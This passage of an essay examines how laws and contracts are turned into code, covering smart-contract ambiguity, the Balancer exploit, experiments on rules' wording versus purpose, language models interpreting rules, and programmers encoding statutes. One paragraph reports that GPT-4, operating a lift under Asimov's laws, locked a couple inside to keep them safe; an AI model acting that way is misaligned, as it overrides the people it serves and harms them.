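Running the program cannot settle which of these should have legal effect. Grimmelmann imagines a cash machine that pays $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons, and notes that if code is always law, then "bug is law" too. An American appeals court preferred the ordinary meaning when it held that Robert Morris was not authorised to spread a worm by exploiting holes in programs such as sendmail. But the literal meaning is sometimes fairer. Website owners can use the command "Disallow" to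 list pages that search engines should skip. If an owner types "Dsallow", a human reader would spot the mistake, but it would be unreasonable to expect every search engine to anticipate every misspelling.

Ordinary meaning also has a limit. Suppose the bank had wanted customers to give thirty days' notice before withdrawing money, but the programmer forgot to include the requirement. Nothing in the function would look wrong, so another programmer would have to ask what the account was for to find out whether immediate withdrawal was a bug or a feature.

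### Who decides what a correct computer does

Even the literal meaning of program code depends on what counts as a correct computer. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, gives the example of the expression 3/2 in the programming language Python. Version 2.7.15 returns 1 because its slash drops any remainder, while version 3.7.1 returns 1.5. A contract that paid each of two partners half of three coins would pay different sums under the two versions without either computer malfunctioning, because the people who maintain and use Python changed what the slash does.

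Programmers record such agreements in manuals, mathematical definitions, sets of test cases and reference implementations, which are versions of the software whose behaviour everyone agrees to treat as correct. Even these can leave gaps. For example, mathematicians disagree about the value of zero to the power of zero, and the standard Python software returns 1 for whole numbers but an error for numbers of its Decimal type.

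The computer scientist Marieke Huisman objected, in a published reply to Grimmelmann's later essay, that a program's meaning is well defined by its formal semantics, a mathematical description of its behaviour with which every other description must agree. The essay had already argued that formal semantics can contain mistakes and have no authority until a community adopts them. Both points are true, but they do not show that programs are usually ambiguous. The rules of chess are also a convention, and competent players do not argue about whether a position is checkmate. Such a convention causes trouble mainly when it changes or breaks down.

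Code on a blockchain sometimes needs interpreting. In 2017 Bitcoin's users disagreed about whether to raise the maximum size of a block from one megabyte to eight. Those who wanted larger blocks created a separate chain, Bitcoin Cash, so an eight-megabyte block became valid on one chain and invalid on the other. The DAO's written terms deferred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and after the hard fork two chains fitted that description. Grimmelmann compares the gradual drift of ordinary language with the "occasional earthquakes" of blockchain languages. The parties to a smart contract can specify a version or a chain in advance, but they cannot make everyone else keep using it.

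### The reasonable coder

English courts interpret a written contract by asking what it would mean to a reasonable reader who knew the background. For terms in code, the Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) recommends asking what the code would appear to instruct the computer to do, as read by a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who knows the programming language. Expert programmers would help the court much as translators do, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *UK Law Commission confirms flexibility of the common law*. The judge would still decide the legal question.

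The alternative was to ask what the code means to a functioning computer, which in practice amounts to running it. In the Commission's example, Alice and Bob make a contract, entirely in code, that pays Alice 10 Ether a week. In the third week, an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language causes the program to pay only five. If the code means whatever it does when run, Alice was owed only five. A reasonable coder, however, could say that the program appeared to instruct a payment of 10, which would let Alice claim the other five.

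Bob might reply that he promised 10 only while the platform was working normally. The coder is less useful here, because knowing the language helps establish what the program appeared to instruct, but not who should bear the risk of an upgrade that neither party considered.

The Commission found some support in a Supreme Court case about a tax return. The taxpayer, Mr Tooth, had entered an employment loss in the box for partnership losses and explained this in a comments space that the tax authority's computer could not read. The authority argued for reading the return box by box. The court called this "a very unattractive argument", because an English document means the same thing even if its recipient chooses to have a machine read it. But the judges expressly left out documents written in computer language, so the case does not settle how to read code. The Commission also accepts that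 if the parties placed their terms in machine code that no human can read, those terms would mean whatever the code does when a computer runs it.

It is unclear how the test would apply to the withdrawal function. Read alone, the last line instructs the computer to add. But the Commission wants the court to consider context, and defends the test as a way to learn what the parties intended the code to do. A coder who considered context and intention would say that the balance should have fallen. This seems the better reading of the advice, and it makes the test very close to Grimmelmann's ordinary functional meaning. The two also share a weakness, since a coder can recognise a slip more easily than a term that everyone forgot. The Georgetown law professor Klass notes that scholars still disagree about whether the code of a smart contract is comparable to a contractual writing in the first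 place.

### What a proof about code proves

Programmers have a stricter way of catching slips, called formal verification. They write a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, and use software, like the solver that Heydari and Leowald proposed for legal rules, to prove that the program meets it. In Huisman's research, a specification consists of a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the guaranteed result. For the withdrawal function, the precondition could be that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance. The postcondition would be

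new balance = old balance − amount.

The proof fails for the function with the plus sign and succeeds once the programmer corrects it.

However, the corrected function would still let a stranger empty the account, because it doesn't check who is asking. The proof remains valid, since the specification doesn't mention identity either. As Grimmelmann puts it, no formal proof can show that the specification corresponds to anything in the outside world.

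### The Balancer case

On 3 November 2025 an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer, a set of smart contracts for exchanging digital tokens. Each Balancer pool holds several tokens and uses a formula to price trades so that the pool keeps its value. People who supply the tokens receive shares in the pool. In the type of pool the attacker chose, traders could exchange those shares like any other token.

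The fault was in the rounding. When a trader asked for a certain amount of a token, the program multiplied that amount by an exchange rate and rounded the result down to a whole number of units, each a billionth of a billionth of a token. Verichains' *Balancer Exploit*, a security firm's analysis, works through one such trade:

17 × 1.058 ≈ 17.99, rounded down to 17.

The pool then set its price as if only 17 units had left, about 5.5% below the true figure. On a trade of 17 million units, the same rounding would lose less than one unit out of almost 18 million.

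The attacker therefore had to make the pool very small. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that Balancer let traders owe it pool shares during a series of trades. The attacker exchanged borrowed shares for nearly all the pool's tokens, leaving only 18 units of one token, then took out 17 of them and repeated the process. Each undercharged trade reduced the pool's calculated value, which lowered the share price. The attacker could then buy back the borrowed shares cheaply, settle the debt and keep the difference.

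Several firms had already examined Balancer's code. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes three reviews the company carried out in 2021. In one, its auditors found the same rounding problem in a different type of pool, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there, and recorded its severity as undetermined. In 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that the attacker later drained, but the agreed scope excluded the library containing the relevant mathematics.

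Certora formally verified parts of Balancer's pools in 2022. It proved that users' shares never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody can create new shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets. Neither property limits how little the pool can charge for a trade. With hindsight, Certora identified two other properties that would have exposed the fault. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share.

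The Balancer case is good evidence that competent specialists can leave out an important part of a program's purpose, even when the program holds a great deal of money. It does little to show that nobody can specify that purpose, because Balancer's developers would surely have agreed to both requirements if asked, and Certora says it routinely proves such properties for other systems.

The case is also hard to resolve with the reasonable coder test. Balancer's programmers knew about the rounding, and wrote in a comment beside the code that its impact was "expected to be minimal". The line did what they wanted, unlike the plus sign in the withdrawal function. A coder who looked only at that line would say that it instructs the computer to round down, but if asked about the whole pool would say that it was not supposed to give its assets away. The answer depends on how much of the program counts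 as context, as it did with Mr Tooth's tax return.

On some of the affected blockchains, users then changed what the network would enforce. Berachain's validators, who approve new blocks, halted their chain for an emergency hard fork to protect about $12 million, as The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) reported. Gnosis Chain froze $9.4 million of the stolen assets and carried out a hard fork to return them. Its head of infrastructure told The Defiant, in *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*, that this did not alter the chain's history. A pseudonymous critic thought the freeze had already damaged the chain's immutability. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) put the total loss at over $125 million, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

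A program can also fail because it receives a false message. *Kelp DAO audit passed, $292M left anyway*, published by the verification firm Runtime Verification, describes a contract that worked as its designers had intended when it released $292 million. The attacker had compromised the one outside signer whose confirmation the contract required. A proof about the contract's code could not have shown that the signer was honest.

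### Do smart contracts need human-level judgment?

The opening post of *Are smart contracts AI-complete* argues that this dependence on outside facts is a general problem. A task is AI-complete if only an artificial intelligence with human-level general ability could do it. The post's example is a contract that pays when goods arrive, which raises the question of how a program could define the goods, delivery and possession. A person could confirm the delivery, but that brings back the human judgment that the smart contract was meant to avoid. An automatic system could confirm it instead, but somebody might hack or trick the system. A program that relied on news headlines would still be using human judgment, only less directly.

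One participant imagined paying for a website that had to be "standards conforming, informative, and aesthetically pleasing". Defining those words mathematically would be impossibly difficult or cost many times more than building the site.

Others pointed out that some agreements need no such judgment. A program can hold a prize for the first person to find the prime factors of a large number, check the answer and pay the winner, even centuries after the sponsor has died. But the creator of b-money, an early design for digital currency, thought few applications were like this. Even when the goods are digital, a buyer and seller can disagree about whether the buyer received what they ordered.

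The best reply was that people can supply the judgment. A dozen or so lines of code could collect signed opinions from, say, a delivery company and several other organisations, and give each a weight. An AI would add millions of lines that might contain bugs. So the thread's title is too strong, because a smart contract needs an artificial judge only if its users refuse to rely on human ones. Language models can now assess a website's appearance, which nobody in the 2016 discussion could take for granted. The parties would still have to agree on the model and the evidence to give it.

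### How far code narrows disagreement

Code is still much less ambiguous than ordinary language. In the American case *Frigaliment*, a buyer and a seller agreed on 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken. The buyer expected young birds for broiling and frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The court considered dictionaries, the negotiations, trade usage, government standards and market prices, and found evidence on both sides. The buyer lost because it failed to prove the narrower meaning. If two people disagreed about whether 3/2 in a Python contract equals 1 or 1.5, they would only have to check which version of Python the contract used.

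Grimmelmann, who discusses the chicken case, accepts much of this. A program's meaning is far more definite than that of a typical English phrase, as long as everyone uses the same implementation. Translating a term into code can also force the parties to work out what they want. If the chicken contract had required a maximum age for the birds, the buyer and seller would probably have discovered their disagreement before shipping anything, although somebody would still have had to inspect the birds. Grimmelmann adds that smart contracts can be useful without being perfect, since legal contracts have worked adequately for thousands of years despite their ambiguities.

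Verification tools can also rule out whole classes of error in a program, while Grimmelmann says that we have "only the faintest idea" how to do the same for law. For the newer version of Balancer, Certora proved that a trader cannot profit by swapping one token for another and back. The full system was too complex for the prover, so Certora used a simplified model of the pools, but the proof covers every possible amount, including the tiny ones that the attacker used. A written specification could also help in court. Huisman suggests treating it as the program's intended meaning, and Grimmelmann agrees that it will often be the best evidence of what the code was for.

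Even without a proof, the parties can test a program before they sign. The buyer and seller in the late-delivery contract could enter a delay of four weeks and one day, see which of the two penalties the program returned, and argue about it before any equipment was late.

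## How people and language models apply a rule when its words and purpose conflict

Testing a program shows what it will do, but not whether people would agree that it applied the rule correctly. Psychologists have studied that question using invented cases in which a rule's words conflict with its purpose. Other researchers have given language models the same kind of case, partly to see whether software could supply the judgment that fixed code lacks.

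### The guide dog and the monkey

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, describe a city that bans dogs from restaurants after diners complain about unruly pet dogs. A customer with an unruly dog violates both the words and the purpose of the ban, and a customer with no animal violates neither. A blind customer with a well-behaved guide dog violates only the words, while a performer with a misbehaving pet monkey violates only the purpose. A program that encoded only the ban's words would turn away the guide dog and let in the monkey.

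These four cases cover every combination of violating or not violating the rule's text and purpose, so researchers can measure the two influences separately. They usually ask how strongly people agree that the customer broke the rule, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The effect of text is the average score in the two cases that violate the text, minus the average in the two that don't. The effect of purpose is calculated the same way.

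### Tickets for breaking the words

In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) asked 81 adults to imagine driving on a country road with a limit of 55 mph, which the law justified as a safety measure. Some imagined driving at 57 mph and the others at 87 mph. In the slower group, 75% accepted that they had acted illegally, but nobody thought they should get a ticket. In the faster group, 88% thought they should get one.

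People may forgive small violations, so a second experiment used a rule that a car either breaks or doesn't. A car park prohibited parking "upon or across the line", to stop cars from obstructing each other. When a photograph showed the car sticking out into the next space, 97% of participants said it should get a ticket, compared with 52% when there was only a wall on that side.

Another experiment compared the two kinds of violation. In the scenario, a university let any car with a disabled licence plate use its disabled spaces. Among participants who imagined being disabled and borrowing a friend's car without the plate, 57% thought they should get a ticket, compared with 33% of those who imagined having the plate but no disability. Garcia and colleagues emphasise the second figure, because these drivers had complied with the rule as written. The rule's words still seem to have mattered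 more to participants than its purpose, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance with only 60 participants.

Garcia and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers write such rules because an officer can check a plate much more easily than a driver's health. A programmer would choose the plate for the same reason, so in this case the gap between words and purpose would exist before anyone wrote code.

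### Whose purpose do people follow?

In 2019 the High Court of Ireland rejected a citizenship application from Roderick Jones, an Australian. The statute required a year of "continuous residence", and the court, citing a dictionary, took this to mean unbroken physical presence, which even a day trip abroad would interrupt. The Court of Appeal found that too literal and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. A programmer could easily encode either reading, as a limit of 0 or 42 days, but the 42-day limit does not appear in the statute.

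Flanagan and colleagues, who discuss the case, tested whether people who depart from a rule's words are following the lawmaker's aim or applying their own moral views. They gave 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland rules that had either a good purpose or an immoral one. In one example, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students' average scores were as follows.

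| What the person violated | Rule with a good purpose | Rule with an immoral purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither words nor purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Words only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

For rules with a good purpose, the effect of text is

(4.55 + 6.25)/2 − (1.62 + 3.96)/2 = 2.61 points,

and the effect of purpose is

(3.96 + 6.25)/2 − (1.62 + 4.55)/2 = 2.02 points.

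The students gave weight to the lawmaker's purpose only when they approved of it. For rules with an immoral purpose, the effect of text is almost the same, at 2.60 points, but the effect of purpose falls to 0.35 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Participants' moral views also affected their verdicts when those views had nothing to do with the rule. In another experiment, some participants learned that the owner of the guide dog was cruelly carrying it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four such scenarios, the average score for people who had violated only the words of the rule rose from 2.60 to 4.37 if they had also behaved badly. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Flanagan and colleagues let participants report their disapproval separately, in case they had been using the question about the rule to express it.

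This supports the textualist worry that judges who look for a purpose will find their own preferences. It also shows an advantage of hardcoding that its supporters rarely mention. A program would treat the kind owner and the cruel one alike, because the ban on dogs doesn't mention cruelty.

### Why strangers agree on the words

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports a survey experiment in 15 countries. People relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, by a margin that varied between countries. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were more willing to set aside their moral judgment of the conduct in question.

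A further experiment suggests why this attitude might develop. Giving two players who could not communicate an incentive to reach the same verdict made them rely more on the rule's literal meaning. Suppose you would let the guide dog in, but you win only if a stranger gives the same answer. You don't know whether the stranger would make an exception, so you may fall back on the literal meaning of "dog", which you both know.

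This may be the best psychological argument for applying rules without regard to their purpose. People in a large and divided society have to predict how officials and other citizens will apply a rule, and they can do that more easily from its words than from one another's moral views. But the players agreed on a meaning they already shared. A program that treats "vehicle" as a list of seven yes-or-no facts helps strangers agree only if they can find out what it will do.

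### What a programmer loses by encoding only the words

A program that encodes only the text gives the expected answer whenever text and purpose agree. When they conflict, people are often divided, so many would accept the program's answer and many would think it wrong. The students' averages for the two kinds of conflict were 4.55 and 3.96, close to the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 2 in both cases, which is what answers distributed evenly across the scale would produce.

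Penalties are a more serious problem. A police officer who sees a driver doing 57 mph can recognise the breach and drive on. People decide separately whether a driver broke the limit and whether to penalise the driver, but a camera that issues a fine at 55.1 mph combines the two decisions. Programmers can partly fix this by adding a tolerance of, say, five miles an hour, but no tolerance in inches would distinguish the car beside the wall from the car blocking a space.

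The experiments don't show how often a rule's words and purpose conflict, because the researchers deliberately included as many cases of conflict as of agreement. Conflicts are presumably much rarer in practice, since most restaurant customers bring no animal and very few bring a monkey.

### Do language models respond to purpose?

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions about situations its makers were never told about, so it might be able to consider a rule's purpose when interpreting it. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested this on 13 models in five experiments.

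The dog and monkey cases were already on the internet, so a model could have learned them along with people's answers. To rule out memorisation, the researchers wrote matching new cases, including one with a squawking parrot instead of a monkey. By January 2025 they had collected answers from 115 people and from 240 runs of each of four models, none of which had training data from after May 2024.

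Violating the words raised people's scores by 3.08 points in the old cases and 2.78 in the new ones. The models' effects were similar or larger:

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of text, four models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| Effect of purpose, four models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

The researchers tried to make the two sets of cases equivalent and predicted that people would treat them alike. Instead, people gave the rule's wording slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did every model. A model that was only repeating memorised answers would be unlikely to reproduce this unexpected difference.

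In a second experiment, Nunes and colleagues tested four newer and cheaper models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini. They varied the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Text and purpose both still affected the answers, but text had about twice the effect (1.75 to 2.72 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose). The models' average answers had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's averages, where 1 would be a perfect match.

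That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because half the cases in this design contain no conflict between words and purpose. A program that answered "yes" whenever somebody violated the words, and "no" otherwise, would correlate at about 0.79 with the Irish students' four averages for good purposes. The separate effect of purpose is better evidence, because such a program would show no effect of purpose.

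Some models also responded to instructions that should have made no difference. Flanagan and colleagues found that people rely more on a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more on its words after a forced delay. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had four seconds or that they must reflect for 15 seconds, although the models did the same amount of computation either way. The instructions had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. But when a case violated only the rule's words, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a breach 54% of the time when told it had four seconds and 70% of the time when told to reflect. All four of the newer, cheaper models changed their answers to some extent, two of them in the same direction as people.

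Letting models reason more before they answered made little difference. Of five models available by July 2026, three showed no detectable change. For Claude Sonnet 5, violating a rule's words raised the chance of a "yes" by 79 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 69 at the highest.

These results are good evidence that current models can take account of a rule's purpose when they apply the rule to a new case, which fixed code cannot do. But each case stated the purpose in a sentence, so the models did not have to work it out or choose between competing purposes, as when some councillors wanted a quiet park and others wanted a safe one.

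### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Real judges work from precedents and opposing arguments, which seldom state a rule's purpose so plainly. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 American federal judges a realistic file of this kind, about a car accident that severely injured a passenger. A court had already valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and she and the driver both lived in the other. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

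In half of the conditions, the case was in a Wyoming court, which had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in a South Dakota court, which had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people had lived. They also varied which person deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

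In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5, testing each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while the judges had chosen it in 52% of cases. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a significant tendency to favour the more sympathetic party.

Newer models generally did better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, while GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the parties had lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

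If the expected answers are correct, a two-line program could produce all of them, with one line for Wyoming and one for South Dakota. GPT-5 worked out those two lines from the facts, the precedents and two opposing memoranda. That could be very useful to somebody encoding a body of case law, but these scores don't measure skill at reading purpose, and they aren't evidence that the model would know when to depart from the result those lines give.

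Posner and Saran saw the same tendency in an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (2026). They had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges and a group of law students. The judges gave precedent little weight and tended to favour a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, much as the students had.

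### When a departure is discretion

The judges probably did better than the 52% figure suggests. Under South Dakota's standard, courts consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. An official comment says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to be the right one. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the rental of the car and the passenger's medical treatment had all taken place there. Posner and Saran doubt that this was an error, because applying a standard involves weighing such facts, as the judge did.

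Many judges also seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied Kansas law, although it was the expected answer for 46%. The judges in South Dakota who had to cap a sympathetic plaintiff's award reached the expected answer 18% of the time. A judge may reasonably think a standard lets them give some weight to whether a badly injured person loses half a million dollars.

But discretion can't explain all of the results, because Wyoming's rule gives judges nothing to weigh, and only a third of them followed it when it would have capped a sympathetic plaintiff's damages. Fewer than eight judges on average saw each version of the case, so the exact percentages mean little, but some judges apparently either misread a clear rule or declined to apply it. Whether that counts against them depends on whether judges may depart from a statute's words to serve its purpose, as Judge Earl did and Judge Gray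 refused to do in the case about Elmer Palmer's inheritance.

GPT-5 therefore seems to resemble Gray more than Earl, while the models in the restaurant experiments gave purpose considerable weight. This is probably because the tasks differed. Nunes and colleagues asked an everyday question and stated the purpose beside the rule, whereas Posner and Saran told the model that it was a federal judge and supplied precedents. Whoever writes the instructions can probably influence whether a model favors a rule's words or its purpose.

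### Models that disagree with one another

Researchers have found more disagreement when the rules are vaguer. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic used to train its Claude models. They asked five openly available models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

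Few statutes are as vague as that, so these numbers probably overstate how much models would disagree about ordinary law. Still, the disagreement shows that using a model doesn't remove the need for interpretation. If a government replaced one model with another, the same wording could produce different decisions.

The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 methods based on legal practice. One resembled textualism, and another resembled purposive interpretation. They measured disagreement by its entropy,

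H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of models that give each verdict. Using logarithms to base 2, five unanimous models score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, naming a method usually lowered the average score, although some methods did little for some rules. Somebody still has to choose the method, and that choice is the old dispute between textualism and purpose.

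When the models weren't told how to interpret rules, they tended to read them broadly, which can be as harmful as reading them too literally. In one dialogue, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a passenger said that a deadly virus had caused a lockdown, GPT-4 read the law's purpose so broadly that it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

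### Does rewording the question still change the answer?

Judges have begun to consult language models about the meaning of words. In an American insurance dispute that depended partly on whether installing a trampoline in the ground counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model such a question assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. If ordinary speakers disagree about whether the word covers trampolines, a confident "yes" hides their disagreement.

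A model's interpretation may also depend heavily on how the judge phrases the question, according to evidence cited in *Prompting from the bench* (2025). Posner and Saran describe a study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly gave the same legal disputes to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation.

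Newer models are much more consistent, especially on questions with an agreed answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97% of the questions in an American law school admission test. The few mistakes by leading models were also consistent, so asking again would not have exposed them. GPT-5 also kept its perfect score in the car accident case after Posner and Saran changed its instructions.

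Models' answers can still change with the way a request is set up. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question three times under each of four set-ups. Between two of these set-ups, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 2 of its 90 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 7, and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, changed 24. Qwen had answered consistently whenever the set-up stayed the same, so an agency that tested it only by repeating identical requests would not have detected these changes.

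Rewording can also change models' answers to moral questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reversed their verdict on one of ten dilemmas when researchers reworded it. Ten dilemmas are too few to estimate how often this happens. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) similarly finds that in legal interpretation, leading models are less sensitive to framing than small ones but still sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers. It therefore recommends using them mainly to generate arguments for a human judge to assess.

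People are inconsistent too. 61 federal judges disagreed about one car accident, and compared with that, changing 2 answers in 90 is excellent. But the judges' errors are largely independent, while every office that uses a model shares its errors. In the first restaurant experiment, repeated runs of a model also varied less than different people did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 varied about half as much. If a model misreads a rule, it may therefore misread it for almost everybody, and a small change in the instructions could affect thousands of cases at once.

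### Why judging each case is not hardcoding

Suppose the late-delivery contract sends weather reports and port notices to a language model, which decides whether the storm was force majeure. The 10.5% penalty is still hardcoded, but the force majeure exception is not, because the contract only states the question and the model answers it after the storm, as a judge would. In Kaplow's terms, the parties have chosen a standard and found a cheap way to apply it.

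The seller can read the program and work out the penalty for a four-week delay before signing. If a language model decides which storms count, nobody can predict its decisions by reading the billions of numbers inside it. The seller could test it on imaginary storms, but each answer would cover only the storm described, and might change with the description. There is also no proof like Certora's for Balancer to establish which events a model will treat as ones a sensible seller "could not reasonably have foreseen".

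The parties could freeze the model by fixing its version, its instructions and every source of randomness. The same description would then always produce the same answer, and the model would be a fixed program written before the dispute. But neither the parties nor the programmer would have decided what should happen after this particular storm. The parties would only have chosen a decision-maker, as they do when they name an arbitrator. A frozen model would also let the seller test different descriptions of the storm in private and submit the one that produced the answer the seller wanted.

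Using a model can still be a good idea because it can respond to the parent with the dying child at the park gate, for whom the coded rule had no entry, and it costs much less than a hearing. If a court can correct the model's answer, this is automated application with a more flexible program. If the contract makes the answer final, the seller gives up knowing the result in advance and gets no hearing afterwards.

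## What happens when people are asked to turn a statute into code

Researchers have watched people encode a speed limit, a bankruptcy law and a copyright law. Each time, people given the same text wrote noticeably different programs.

### A speed limit and one commute

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to encode, since a program only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from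 a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand.

The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains implementing the intent as tolerating minor infractions. The third group received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, along with a spoken briefing on what it required.

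*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Students who had coded the letter of the law were especially likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) adds that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in that hour. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

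A short example shows how the totals can differ so much. Suppose the limit is 55 mph and seven consecutive readings are 56, 57, 54, 56, 58, 55 and 57. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues five tickets. One that treats each unbroken run of such readings as a single offence issues three, and one that tickets every reading but allows a 5 mph tolerance issues none.

A speed limit law may not specify how many offences a driver commits by speeding for ten minutes. That hardly mattered when an officer took one reading with a speed gun, but anyone writing a program that receives continuous readings has to decide how to count offences. Counting each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence may be unfair, because a driver whose speed keeps drifting across the limit gets a new ticket each time. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had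 set the cruise control to exactly that speed.

Programmers given the same instructions would probably disagree less than the full range of results suggests, because the researchers told one group to be strict and another to be lenient. A legislature could also settle the counting question in a sentence. Shay and colleagues recommended that the responsible authority write a specification and test the software rigorously. Encoding the rule is useful here because it exposes the gap before anyone is fined.

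The size of the fine is a harder problem. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislatures probably wrote such laws assuming that enforcement would be laborious and therefore incomplete. If the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred, a $200 fine costs a regular speeder an average of $2 a trip. A program that catches every trip raises the cost to $200 without any change to the statute. Programmers can avoid this by making the technology depart from the written rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, found such a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its enforcement.

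*When logic lays down the law* (2018) found a similar lack of detail in a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Software enforces the regulation, but the text is often unclear, so programmers end up deciding what is legally correct. The paper argues that such laws should be as precise as mathematics, and suggests a legislature could even make the algorithm the official law.

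### A bankruptcy law in three hours

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) chose a more complicated text and recorded how people worked on it. They recruited 19 computer science students or recent graduates and six law students, and divided them into 15 teams. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. The teams had up to five hours and took about three on average, including a warm-up exercise.

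In the United States, bankruptcy can cancel many of a person's debts, but section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists exceptions. The teams received an excerpt covering debts from fraud or theft, domestic support such as child support, and certain educational debts. These educational debts survive bankruptcy unless keeping them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependants. Each team had to build a web page that asked users about their circumstances and predicted whether the section applied to them.

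Courts consider each type of debt separately, so somebody who owes both child support and a student loan needs two answers. The child support debt survives bankruptcy, but a court may cancel the loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three types of debt. Some programmers thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped before asking about student loans.

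Several teams also believed that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer admitted that this "doesn't seem right" but decided that the text allowed it. Escher and colleagues call this approach textualist, but a competent textualist judge would read the excerpt alongside the rest of bankruptcy law and reject that reading. The programmers spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students. If the programmers had asked why Congress would let fraudsters escape debts this way, they might have reread the text. Thinking about a law's purpose can help readers notice that they have misread it, even when its words and purpose don't conflict.

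Adding a law student did not obviously help with this part of the task. One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine teams of programmers. The law students generally described the law correctly, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave the programmers often failed to cover people with several debts. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. Programmers sometimes followed these documents even after the law students had corrected the mistakes aloud. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

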